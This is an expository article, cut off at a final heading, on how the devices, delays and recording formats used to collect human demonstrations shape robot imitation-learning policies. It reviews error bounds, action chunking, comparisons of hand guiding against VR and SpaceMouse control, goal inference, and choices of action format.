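# How the interface used to collect human demonstrations shapes what a learned agent does

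## How imitation learning works and where the interface enters

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a program that operates a computer, to copy recorded behaviour. A person performs a task, software records the performance, and a learning algorithm fits a model that produces similar behaviour on its own. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, hardly anyone can write down the angles and forces involved in putting a cup on a shelf, though most people can do it.

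The person who produces the recorded behaviour is called the demonstrator, or the operator if they are controlling a robot. The demonstration interface consists of the input device, display, control software and recording format that lie between the demonstrator's intention and the saved file. Training uses only this file, so the agent learns the interface's changes and omissions as if the demonstrator had intended them.

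### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Each demonstration is a trajectory, a sequence of observations and actions $o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T$. An observation is what the software records at one time step and later gives to the trained model. For a robot, this is usually camera images and joint positions. An action is the command at that step, such as "move the gripper one centimetre left and keep it closed". The action space is the set of available commands and the form in which the software writes them. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the interface between a neural network's predictions and the physical hardware.

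The trained model is a policy, a function $\hat\pi$ from observations to actions. Training cuts the trajectories into pairs and adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded observation lies close to the recorded action. One standard loss, which Feng and colleagues use for some of their policies, is the squared error averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\big|\hat\pi(o) - a\big|^2$$

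The output that minimises squared error is the average of the actions recorded for a given observation. If half the demonstrators steer around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers into the bottle. To avoid this, many current policies model the whole distribution of actions for an observation and sample one action from it at test time.

The trained policy runs without the demonstrator. It receives an observation and outputs an action, the robot executes the action, and the cameras capture the next observation, which depends on what the robot just did.

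### Why small errors grow

That dependence breaks an assumption behind supervised learning, namely that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of every recorded path. No demonstration covers the new position, the next output is a poorer guess, and the drift gets worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning consequently worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

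$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the trained policy picks a different action from the demonstrator on the observations the demonstrator encounters. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1. $T$ is squared because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake and, in the worst case, never recovers, so up to $T$ steps go wrong afterwards. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow this way.

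Ross and colleagues cite one from Kääriäinen's work on sequence prediction. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training the earlier item is always correct, while at test time it is the model's own last output. With error rate $\epsilon$, their formula for the expected number of mistakes over $T$ items amounts to the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

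Each term is the chance that item $t$ is wrong, which starts at $\epsilon$ and climbs towards one half.

Take an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, which is ten seconds of robot control at ten actions per second. If mistakes did not feed on one another, the model would make 0.1 of them per run. The formula gives 4.7. At 200 steps it gives 17.7, nearly four times as many for twice the length. (The general bound allows 10 and 40.)

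The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, goes astray in its own fashion, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state it visited. Those pairs join the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts the demonstrator's job as a question: do I agree with the learner's action, and if not, what was the right one? After enough rounds, one of the policies in the series satisfies

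$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where the last term does not grow with $T$. The error $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that a single policy could achieve on the states the learners themselves visited. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the growth is linear. With $u = 2$ and the numbers above, the growing term comes to 0.2, although $\epsilon_N$ may well exceed $\epsilon$, since the learner's own states include awkward ones. If one slip ruins everything after it, as with a dropped glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the square returns. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited trajectories in each round.

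DAgger beat earlier methods in a kart-racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The labeling is harder for a human, who has to give the correct joystick position for situations they did not steer into, without seeing their corrections take effect. Few input devices suit this task.

### Continuous actions and action chunks

Both bounds count an action as right or wrong, which is reasonable for key presses or menu choices. But a joystick deflection is a real number that a policy will practically never match exactly, so the bounds are not useful there. Error grows at most polynomially with the task's length when actions are discrete, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it can grow exponentially when they are continuous. This can happen even when the demonstrator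 is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies away.

Their proof constructs two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. The behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other, so a policy that imitates well on the recorded states will destabilise one of them. This is a worst-case result. It shows that such systems exist, but a given kitchen task may be nothing like them. It also covers only smooth policies that react to the current state alone, with any randomness independent of that state. Policies outside that class can avoid this failure, and so can simple behaviour cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system itself may be unstable, changing the policy class no longer helps.

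Robotics policies now routinely predict actions in chunks. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts in one step, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy uses a new observation. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, for example, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies to predict 16 actions and executed the first 8. Researchers agree that chunks help, but there is less agreement about why.

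Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use control theory to explain why action chunking helps. A policy that corrects itself at every step can create a feedback loop that amplifies its errors, and executing a chunk of actions interrupts that loop. If the system settles down without feedback from the policy, executing sufficiently long chunks removes the exponential growth in error, and fairly short chunks are enough. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not have this effect. Whether the system settles down without policy feedback depends on the action space. A robot arm typically settles this way only when the actions are target positions for the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

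Where the condition fails, Zhang and colleagues instead recommend a change made entirely within the demonstration interface. In some demonstrations, the control software adds random noise to the demonstrator's command before the robot executes it, but records the command without the noise. The data then contain small disturbances and the demonstrator's recoveries from them, without DAgger's repeated rounds.

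Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) offered a rival account in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They compared chunking with a simpler policy that outputs one action at a time, based on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies that used the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2%, and delayed policies 94.0%. An older observation has the advantage of predating the latest errors. In their analysis, a single-step policy's error can grow like $2^T$, while a chunk or delay of $k$ steps lowers the bound to $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the policy predicts that far ahead accurately. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, that is roughly $10^{30}$ against $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, though neither number is a forecast. How fast errors build also depends on how the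 same movement is represented. Lazzati and colleagues note that the growth falls to $T^2$ and $T^2/k$ when actions are absolute positions, because each command then largely fixes where the arm ends up, whatever came before.

Delay explains only part of the benefit of chunking. On a hard simulated tool-hanging task, success was 28.0% for single-step policies, 51.6% with a delay and 75.2% with chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to an averaging effect, similar to that of an ensemble of models, because a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages. Choosing the delay at random at each step uses all those ages without executing any chunk, and it closed most of the remaining gap, raising success to 71.8%.

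They also measured the demonstrations themselves and found that, on the 90 tasks, a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. If the demonstrators had reacted only to the present, the newest observation would have predicted their actions at least as well. Some of this comes from pauses. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling, while nothing in the scene changed. A policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish the start of such a pause from its end.

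### A model of the interface

A few symbols are enough to hold all this together. The demonstrator sees $o_H$ and decides what to do according to a policy of their own, $\pi_H$. A delay $d$ passes, made up of the person's reaction time and the machine's latency. A device map $\phi$ turns the intention into an action, and the file stores that action beside an observation $o_R$, which need not be what the person saw:

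$$a_t = \phi\big(\pi_H(o_{H,\,t-d})\big), \qquad \text{saved pair: } (o_{R,t},\, a_t), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid o_R) \approx p(a \mid o_R)$$

The device map comes from Li and colleagues, who write the recorded pairs as $(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho)$, where $x$ is the way of demonstrating and $\rho$ is the environment's dynamics. Their equation uses the same state $s$ for the person and the policy and includes no delay. Splitting $s$ into $o_H$ and $o_R$ accounts for the observation gap, which is the information that the demonstrator used but the policy's observation lacks. More demonstrations through the same interface improve the estimate of $p(a \mid o_R)$ but do not bring that distribution closer to $\pi_H$.

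*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) drew a related distinction much earlier, using two mappings to sort methods by how they gather examples. As *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (Geiger, Hofmann and Schölkopf, 2016) summarises them, the record mapping concerns which aspects of a demonstration the equipment measures and stores, and the embodiment mapping concerns whether the learner can carry out the stored actions directly or someone must first translate them. Both mappings cause problems when a robot with a two-fingered gripper learns from video of a person putting a cup on a shelf, because the camera does not measure the commands sent to the hand and the gripper could not execute them.

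Teleoperation, which means controlling a robot through a separate device, looks good by this standard because the recorded data come from the robot's own sensors and commands. But both mappings start from an action the teacher has already performed, so they don't capture the effects of $\phi$ and $d$, which occur before that point.

### Five places where the interface acts

An operator might use a joystick to put a cup on a shelf while watching through a camera feed. Each part of the model corresponds to something that can vary in this demonstration.

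The range of $\phi$ determines which actions the operator can demonstrate. An operator using a joystick with two axes and a gripper button cannot tilt the cup, so the policy gets no examples of tilting, even though it would be useful under a low shelf.

Within that range, $\phi$ also determines which motions are easy. Pushing the stick along one axis takes no thought, but a smooth diagonal takes constant adjustment, so the operator goes up, stops, and then goes forward. The dataset fills with right-angled paths that the same person would not have made with a bare hand.

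The timing of the operator's action depends on the delay $d$. Suppose the operator sees the cup touch the edge of the shelf and pulls back a few tenths of a second later, when the cup is already tipping. The file then pairs the correction with an image of the tipping cup, and pairs the earlier image of the cup touching the shelf with a command to keep going.

*What is seen* ($o_H$) changes what the demonstrator chooses to do. The depth of the shelf is hard to judge on a flat screen, so the operator moves slowly over the last few centimetres. The same operator might have set the cup down in one movement if they had been standing next to the robot.

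The remaining choice is *what is saved*, which covers both $o_R$ and the form of $a$. Once the cup rests on the shelf, the stick may still command "down" while the arm stands still. A file of commands then contains a downward push, while a file of measured movements shows no movement. *RUMI* (2026) describes a handheld gripper device that can either control a robot or record demonstrations with no robot present. During teleoperation, the device's input is saved as the action. Without a robot, the software reconstructs actions afterwards from the recorded poses, either by shifting the sequence in time or by taking the movement from each pose to the next.

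A change at any of these places may affect the demonstrator (slower work, a tired arm, more failed attempts), the data, or the trained policy's success rate, but an effect on one does not guarantee an effect on the next. For example, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much better an older observation predicted the demonstrators' actions on each of their 90 tasks. They expected chunks to help most where that advantage was largest, but found little correlation between the advantage and the benefit of chunks.

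## One robot arm guided by hand, by VR controller and by SpaceMouse

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the device map $\phi$ by changing the device while keeping the robot, task, person and learning algorithm the same. Li and colleagues did this with a Franka Panda, a seven-joint research arm, guided by hand, by VR controller or by SpaceMouse.

In kinesthetic teaching, or hand guiding, the motors cancel the arm's weight while the demonstrator pushes the arm through the task. With a VR controller, the gripper follows the movement of the demonstrator's hand while a button is held down. Releasing the button stops the arm, so the hand can return to a comfortable position before continuing. A SpaceMouse is a small desk-mounted knob that commands motion in six directions at once. Pushing it sets the gripper's speed and direction, whereas moving the VR controller sets how far the gripper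 goes.

The software converted all three inputs into the same kind of action, a small change in the position and orientation of the end effector, so differences between the policies could not come from the action space. One person, new to all three devices, practised equally with each and then recorded 100 trajectories per device and task, switching devices every ten trajectories and starting from marked positions. The tasks were to pull open a drawer, to pick up a glass and place it upside down elsewhere, and to press the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer.

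Li and colleagues trained a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a sequence of actions, on each dataset. Each policy took two camera views and the arm's pose as input. The researchers tested each one in 20 trials, half under conditions the demonstrations had not covered.

### Why hand guiding won on two tasks and lost on one

Hand guiding produced the best policy on the drawer task, by a wide margin, and on the glass task, where the policy succeeded 70% of the time. On the sanitizer task, it produced a worse policy than either the VR controller or the SpaceMouse.

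The glass task takes the arm close to its joint limits. Someone guiding the arm by hand can feel a joint reach its limit and steer around it, but the VR controller and SpaceMouse don't allow this. The demonstrator's hand-guided paths for this task nearly overlapped. In a separate user study by Li and colleagues, participants struggled to flip the glass by teleoperation, and their paths wandered widely.

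Hand guiding's advantage can be larger when the robot also has fingers to control. *KineDex* (2025) compared hand guiding with teleoperation of a multi-fingered robot hand on five tasks that were feasible with either method. Hand-guided demonstrations almost always succeeded, while teleoperated ones succeeded 39% of the time on average.

The sanitizer result comes from how hand guiding produces actions. While a person pushes the arm, nobody is sending it commands, so there are none to save. Li and colleagues recorded the poses, reset the scene and had the robot replay them, which also kept the demonstrator's hands out of the camera images. The action at each step was the difference between the recorded pose and the robot's current pose during replay:

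$$a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t$$

This works well in free space but not when the arm pushes against a pump, because the arm's controller behaves roughly like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. It applies force only when the two differ.

Suppose the demonstrator pressed the pump down 2 cm. The pump resists with 4 newtons per centimetre of travel, and the controller pushes with 6 newtons per centimetre between the arm and its target. If the robot receives the recorded position as its target, it stops where the two forces balance, at 1.2 cm, and no sanitizer comes out. To reach 2 cm, it needs a target about 3.3 cm down, which is deeper than any position in the recording. An operator with a SpaceMouse supplies that extra depth without thinking about it, because they see that the pump has not moved far enough and keep pushing.

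The principled fix would be to record the force and replay it along with the motion, but the arm had no force sensor. Instead, when a replay failed, Li and colleagues ran a second one and added a multiple of the first run's position error to each action. This pressed the pump down, but it doubled the replay time and produced very jerky actions that did not line up well with the path. The policy then learned from these actions, whose flaws came from the replay software and not from the demonstrator, who had pressed the pump well.

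### Action variance and state diversity

Li and colleagues also wanted a measure of the data that did not require training a policy. Their *action variance* captures how much the recorded actions disagree when the arm is in nearly the same pose:

$$\operatorname{ActionVariance}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,\mathcal{D},K)}\hat a\Big)^2$$

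For each recorded pair, $NN(s,\mathcal{D},K)$ is the set of the $K$ pairs whose arm poses are closest to $s$. The formula averages their actions, takes the squared distance from that average to the recorded action, and averages these squared distances over the dataset.

If a hand-guided arm moves forward by 9, 10, 10 and 11 mm at four moments just in front of the drawer knob, the mean step is 10 mm and the variance is 0.5 mm². If an operator approaches in stops and starts, with steps of 0, 20, 0 and 20 mm, the mean is still 10 mm but the variance is 100 mm². The variance would be roughly the lowest loss that a policy could reach if it saw only the arm's pose and trained on squared error.

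*State diversity* uses the same calculation with states in place of actions, so it measures how widely the visited poses spread. Wide coverage should help, as it does in DAgger, because a policy that drifts is more likely to reach a state that a demonstration visited.

On the drawer and glass tasks, hand guiding produced lower action variance and less jerk than teleoperation, which covered more states. On the sanitizer task, hand guiding produced high action variance and jerk, which is consistent with the poor policy trained on those demonstrations.

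Both measures ignore the camera images, so two actions that differ for a good visual reason, such as a drawer in a different place, count as inconsistent. Li and colleagues reply that starting positions had the same distribution for every device, so the bias is equal across the comparison. State diversity has a worse problem. The recruits' wandering paths with the glass score well on it, although the recruits wandered because they were struggling.

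Because one kind of data was consistent and the other varied, Li and colleagues added a small number of hand-guided demonstrations to a larger number from the VR controller. The mixed sets had higher state diversity than data from any single device, and the best policies trained on them beat single-device policies by 20% on average across the drawer and glass tasks. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations led to success in 15 of 20 trials (75%), compared with 14 of 20 (70%) for 100 hand-guided ones. A 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is about 51% to 91%, so the safer reading for that task is that mixing did no harm and spared the demonstrator much of the work of pushing the arm.

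### What operators prefer

That saving matters because most of the 12 students in the user study preferred hand guiding for getting a robot arm through a particular task, but most told Li and colleagues they would use teleoperation to collect data on a large scale. Half of the students called themselves experts in training robot policies. Each practised with every device until they felt confident, then gave five successful demonstrations with it on each of two tasks. They needed less practice with hand guiding and rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but also the most physically tiring.

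People would rather not spend all day using the device that gave the best policies on two of the three tasks, and most large robot datasets do come from teleoperation.

### Hands on the robot and force readings

Hand guiding also interferes with what the robot's sensors record. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues, 2022), two arms with force sensors between each arm and its gripper held a bracket together and lowered it onto four pegs. When a teacher moved the bracket by hand, the sensors measured the teacher's push along with the contact between bracket and pegs, which made the readings useless for training. When the teacher used a SpaceMouse, the sensors measured only contact with the pegs and the forces between the two arms.

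Hand guiding performed better on most other measures for the eight participants. An average demonstration took 14 seconds with hand guiding and 44 with the SpaceMouse, and the hand-guided motion was smoother. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, hand guiding averaged 31 and the SpaceMouse 59. Participants also found the SpaceMouse more frustrating, although they rated their own performance higher with it.

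The advantages of hand guiding did not carry over to the trained policies. Each policy had 30 trials, and the table gives the results for training sets that included varied starting positions.

| Training data | Fixed start | Varied start |
|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding, no force readings | 100% | 73% |
| SpaceMouse, no force readings | 100% | 70% |
| SpaceMouse with force readings | 93% | 90% |

Without force readings, the quick, smooth demonstrations and the slow, laborious ones produced policies that performed about equally well. The readings seem to have helped when the bracket started somewhere unexpected and landed on top of a peg, a problem the robot could not identify from position alone. The gain from 70% to 90% is six more successes in 30 trials, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten.

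The learner was also unusual in that it used the sensor readings to estimate how far through the task the robot had got, and chose its movements accordingly. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which Stepputtis and colleagues ran as a baseline, failed all 30 attempts. A method that depends so heavily on sensing progress may gain more from force readings than a diffusion policy would.

### Tasks that cannot be done slowly

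The pump, glass and bracket tasks all let the operator stop and think. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) compared the VR controller and the SpaceMouse on two tasks that also allow pauses and two that require a single continuous motion: flipping an object in a pan, and pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle without disturbing it. The 25 participants had up to five attempts at each task.

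On the static tasks, success rates with the VR controller and the SpaceMouse did not differ significantly (94.0% versus 84.0%, and 77.7% versus 76.7%). On the paper task, the success rate was 50.9% with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. On the pan task, 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller succeeded, and none with the SpaceMouse did.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each device maps hand motion to arm motion. With a VR controller, a flick of the wrist becomes a sudden large change of pose, and the arm accelerates hard. The SpaceMouse converts the same flick into a smoothed velocity, and the object stays where it is. The range of $\phi$ therefore depends on timing as well as pose. The SpaceMouse can rotate the gripper in every direction, but it could not do so abruptly enough to flip anything, so a dataset collected with it would contain no successful flips for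 a policy to copy.

The VR controller's quick response also meant that participants often tripped the robot's speed limit when pulling the paper. Still, 92% preferred the VR controller. VR users in Li and colleagues' study were much less positive, complaining that they had to reset the reference pose repeatedly to complete a rotation. The two studies differed in tasks, participants and VR software, so "VR controller" is probably too broad a category to rank.

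The order of testing also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Everyone used the VR controller first, so they were more practised at the tasks, but also more tired, by the time they used the SpaceMouse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the VR demonstrations were of higher quality, but they measured only how well people performed and did not log trajectories or train a policy.

The interface that works better for operators can even produce a worse policy. Moyen, Krohn and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation*, studied a robot with arms on a wheeled base. Some operators steered the base and the arm through separate devices. Others used one VR controller, with software that coordinated the whole body. Across 20 participants, those with separate controls finished a sequence of kitchen tasks 169 seconds faster, with about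 the same success rate.

Moyen and colleagues then trained the same kind of policy on 50 drawer-opening trajectories from each setup. The policy trained on separate-control data succeeded in none of five trials, and the one trained on coordinated-control data succeeded in four of five. They attribute the difference to the base and arm not moving together in the separate-control data, which made the policy more likely to stray into unfamiliar positions. They call the result "not statistically representative". Five trials are very few, the policies had no camera input, and one task is little evidence about other kitchen tasks. The experiment supports little beyond the case for testing policies before choosing an interface by operator speed.

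### How much is due to the person

All the policies in Li and colleagues' comparison learned from the same demonstrator, so differences between people did not affect the results. Someone else might have produced a different ranking.

Older work kept the interface fixed and varied the operators. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually called robomimic after its software, tested six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, using data from operators of different skill. The algorithms' performance depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Robomimic gave researchers a common set of human data of varying quality, and much later work on the subject starts from it.

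Operators also differ a great deal on the same equipment in newer studies. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different amounts of experience supervised a robot hanging mugs and took over when it went wrong. The policy then trained on their corrections, over three rounds of 25 attempts each. The cumulative share of time they spent in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 16.4% to 14.7% for another, and from 34.6% to 19.9% for the third. That third operator still spent a larger share of the time in control at the end than the other two had at the start. Temperament may explain some of the difference, because a nervous supervisor takes over sooner.

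Other experiments show that the interface has a large effect even when the same people give the demonstrations. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), one expert recorded 50 demonstrations with each of two programs that translate human motion into robot motion. The task involved a box standing between wine glasses. Only the translation differed, but the policy trained on one dataset succeeded about three times as often as the policy trained on the other, across three training runs and 250 starting conditions.

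*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared direct teleoperation with a version in which an assistance program helped the operator mesh gears. One policy was trained on each kind of data, with the same number of successful demonstrations, so that neither had the advantage of more successes to learn from. The policy trained on assisted data grasped the gear in 19 of 20 trials and inserted it in 9. The policy trained on direct teleoperation grasped it in 6 and never inserted it.

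How much skill a task demands depends on the device, so these results don't divide into a percentage for the person and a percentage for the device, and such a split probably doesn't exist. Li and colleagues' demonstrator could flip the glass with all three interfaces after practice, while their recruits managed when guiding the arm by hand but struggled with teleoperation. A good interface narrows the difference between operators, so a study that tests only experts will tend to understate the interface's effect. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) found that even how the robot's hand is drawn on screen matters for beginners.

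### When the learner infers a goal

The policies discussed so far copy actions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods instead infer the goal behind the actions. They find a reward function, a score for outcomes, that explains the demonstrations, and the robot then pursues that reward in its own way. In principle, this could free the robot from the device's limits. If the inferred goal is to put the cup on the shelf, the robot need not copy the joystick's right-angled path.

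A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a robot is wrong about those alternatives. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging.

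The standard model supposes that a person with goal $\theta$ picks a demonstration $c$ from a choice set $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(c')\big)}$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward and $\beta$ says how reliably the person picks the best option. The robot applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from $c$ to $\theta$. The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have done, and that is where the device comes in.

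Suppose an operator moves a cup across a desk with a joystick that drives one axis at a time. The direct path passes over a laptop.

| Path | Time | Passes over the laptop | Possible with the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 5 s | yes | no |
| Right-angled | 7 s | no | yes |
| Long way round | 9 s | no | yes |

The robot initially assigns equal probability to two goals. The operator either cares only about time, with a reward of −1 per second, or also dislikes passing over the laptop, which carries an additional penalty of 3. Let $\beta = 1$. The operator takes the right-angled path.

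If the robot accounts for the joystick's limits, it compares only the 7-second and 9-second paths. Someone who cared only about time and someone worried about the laptop would both make the observed choice with probability 0.88, so the odds between the two goals stay even. If the robot instead assumes the diagonal was available, someone who cared only about time would have taken the right-angled path with probability 0.12, and someone worried about the laptop with probability 0.67. The robot's estimate of the probability that the person is worried about the laptop then rises from 50% to 85%. After three identical demonstrations it exceeds 99%, even though the demonstrations provide no evidence of that worry.

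The error also changes what the robot does. At even odds, the expected cost of crossing the laptop is 1.5, so a robot that can move diagonally should move diagonally. At 85%, the expected cost rises to about 2.55, and the robot takes the slower path.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids containing lava to measure how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which options a person had. They drew the person's options and the robot's assumed options at random, then compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned by learning from the correct options. The median loss, or regret, was zero in every condition, so most mistakes about the options made no difference to the reward. Mean regret was also close to zero when the person had the best option. It was 0.228 when the robot assumed all the person's real options plus a better one that the person lacked, as in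 the joystick example.

It rose to 2.059 when the best option was again missing from the person's set and the robot's list also left out some of the options the person did have. The demonstration can then be the worst option on the robot's list. One simulated person had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot knew of was shorter and had even less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

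Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes this reversal less likely. That advice is of limited help with a demonstration device, since the assumed set in the joystick example is already too large. Engineers can do better by listing the movements the device rules out. Movements that are possible but tedious are harder to handle, because most people will avoid them, and a robot that assumes they are as easy as the alternatives will again infer a preference when the control was only awkward to use.

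People can also be wrong about what the controls do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person's actions are close to the best ones under their own beliefs about the controls, even if they are poor choices under the real physics. A learner that assumes the person understands the controls will infer that they intended the resulting mistakes.

The method starts with tasks whose goals the experimenter already knows. The algorithm searches for the beliefs about the controls that best explain the person's actions on these tasks, and it can then use those beliefs to interpret actions on tasks with unknown goals. It needs more than one known task, with different targets, because the actions on a single task would also fit a person who believes that every button leads straight to the target.

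Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fitted a belief that the game ran slower than it did. The software then replaced each key press with the action whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Although the software was overriding their key presses, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

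That experiment tested assistance. To test goal inference, Reddy and colleagues used simulated users in a grid world, where their method recovered the reward accurately and standard inverse reinforcement learning did not. The method assumes that a person's beliefs about the controls stay fixed, which suits a practised operator better than someone in their first hour with a SpaceMouse.

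## The same motion recorded in different forms

Software can record the same movement as numbers in several ways, even when the device, the task and the person stay the same. The demonstrator never notices which way is used, but the choice can change a policy's score by 20 points.

Feng and colleagues compared the common formats using more than 2,000 demonstrations, over 500 trained models and more than 13,000 runs on real robots.

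### Joint or end-effector, absolute or relative

Joint commands give a target angle for each joint of the arm. End-effector commands give a target position and orientation for the gripper, and a calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that put it there. This calculation becomes unreliable in certain poses, such as when the arm is almost straight. Joint commands avoid the calculation, but the policy has to learn how the arm's geometry relates to what the cameras show.

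Both kinds can be absolute, meaning that they state the target itself, or relative, meaning that they state the distance from some reference. A policy that predicts action chunks can measure that distance from the previous step of the chunk or from the robot's pose when the chunk began. Suppose a gripper is 30 cm from the base and moves forward 1 cm per step:

| Form | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
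| Absolute | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Relative to the previous step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative to the start of the chunk | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the whole movement began 10 cm further out, every absolute number would change and the relative ones would stay the same.

In the main single-arm experiment, a six-joint arm had to touch a cube, pick up a cup, and put a cup on a plate. Each task had 250 demonstrations, and relative commands were measured from the start of each chunk. Feng and colleagues trained a regression policy, which minimises squared error, and a flow-matching policy, which turns random noise into actions much as a diffusion policy does. The scores below measure average progress across the three tasks. They include partial credit, such as half for touching the cup without lifting it, so they are higher than success rates would be.

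| Commands | Regression | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| End effector, absolute | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| End effector, relative | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Joint, absolute | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Joint, relative | 88.0 | 95.9 |

The standard errors are between one and about three points, so the advantage of relative commands is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regression policy's scores of 89.6 and 88.0 are practically the same. Each form also ran with the settings that suited it. All the policies predicted 60 actions, or two seconds of movement, but the robot executed only 30 of them with relative commands and all 60 with absolute ones.

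This is compatible with the analysis by Lazzati and colleagues, in which errors grow more slowly with absolute positions, because a format can slow the buildup of errors and still be hard to learn. Feng and colleagues think the difficulty of learning is the main problem with absolute commands. The policy has to work out from camera images where things are in the robot's coordinate system, whereas a relative command requires only the direction and distance from the gripper's current position. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) gives the same explanation for a similar result. In its experiment, policies that used images did better when trained on relative commands than on the same simulated demonstrations converted to absolute form, under identical settings.

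The choice between joint and end-effector commands depends more on circumstances. Joint commands gained most from flow matching and from more data. With relative commands and 100 demonstrations per task, the regression policy averaged 75.6 for end-effector commands and 69.7 for joint commands across four real tasks. With 500 demonstrations, joint commands were slightly ahead, at 91.3 to 90.0. The amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because joint commands also scored 11 to 13 points higher on ten simulated tasks with only 50 demonstrations each.

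End-effector commands did relatively better, and sometimes outperformed joint-angle commands, when one policy had to control two different arms or when training started from $\pi_0$, a model pretrained on data from many robots. That makes sense, since "10 cm forward" means the same thing on any arm, while the effect of "elbow at 40 degrees" depends on the arm's geometry.

A separate simulation study, *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026), supports part of this. It tested four ways of generating actions on household tasks, and relative commands beat absolute ones with all four. The margin ranged from 2.4 points for a policy that chose each number from 512 bins to 21.4 points for ordinary regression, so some of the disadvantage of absolute commands comes from how the network produces its numbers. Joint and end-effector commands differed by less than one point throughout,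 which suggests that joint commands have an advantage only in some set-ups.

### Why summed increments amplify errors

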